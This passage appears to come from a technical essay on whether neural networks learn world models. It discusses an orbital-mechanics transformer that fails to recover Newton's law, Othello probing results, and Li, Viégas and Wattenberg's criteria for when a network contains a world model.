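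The main experiment trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in planets' positions in unseen solar systems. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 100 small tasks whose answers were linear functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

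They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the squared distance. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five did not contain the distance. For a comparison model that received the true state, the same search found Newton's law every time.

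Some of this gap may arise because the comparison model received the masses, whereas the transformer had to infer them from the orbits. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the mass is hard to infer. A ceiling of the kind Garg proposes would show how much of the force anyone could predict from the orbits. The missing masses would not explain why the formulas leave out distance, though, since the transformer received the positions.

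The researchers also tested Othello networks. After fine-tuning to output the board, a network often got it wrong, but the wrong board still had the same legal moves as the true one. In the small tasks, networks tended to give similar answers for different boards with the same legal next moves. Training had rewarded predicting the next move, and such boards are equivalent for that purpose, just as light and heavy parcels behave the same under gentle driving.

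This is consistent with the accurate linear probe. Nanda and colleagues trained their probe on a very large number of games, and it shows that the board is in the activations. The inductive-bias probe shows that a network given only a few examples may still generalise by something other than the board. A poor result therefore does not prove that z lacks the information, because fine-tuning on a small task may fail to find it. A poor result still matters to an engineer who plans to adapt a model with a few examples. Among the Othello networks, those with better inductive-bias scores also did better when the researchers fine-tuned them on new functions of the board.

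### When a network contains a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, all three of whom had worked on the original Othello study, propose criteria for interpreting such results. They split a network into a part that computes activations z from the input and a part that computes the output from z. The network contains a world model M if a simple function g, such as a linear probe, turns z into a simplified description of the world:

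g(z) = φ(w),

where w is the state of the world and φ is also simple, or at least easy for a person to understand. Further conditions exclude trivial cases and describe how the network uses M:

- M is learned if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input.
- M is emergent if no simple function could read it from the output, so that the task did not force the network to represent it.
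- M is causal if it determines some aspect of the output that varies.
- M is local if these relations hold only in some situations, which the researchers think is the most one can expect of a general-purpose network.

These criteria test something other than sufficiency. Suppose the label is a black or white patch in the pickup image. A linear function of the full history can then recover the weight, so an encoder that retains the weight has only preserved information from its input and has not learned a world model in this sense. The parcel robot still needs exactly that information. If the model also outputs the correct toppling rate under hard braking, the weight is easy to recover from the output, so it is not emergent either.

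Li and colleagues do not require M to simulate the results of actions, because they wanted a minimal definition of representing the world's current state. They leave criteria for actions to later work. A network that sorts parcels onto upper and lower shelves could therefore contain a causal model of weight without predicting anything about braking. To test for such predictions, a tester must vary the state and the action together, for example by editing a parcel's weight and comparing gentle driving with hard braking. Both studies of recurrent models kept the action at zero throughout.
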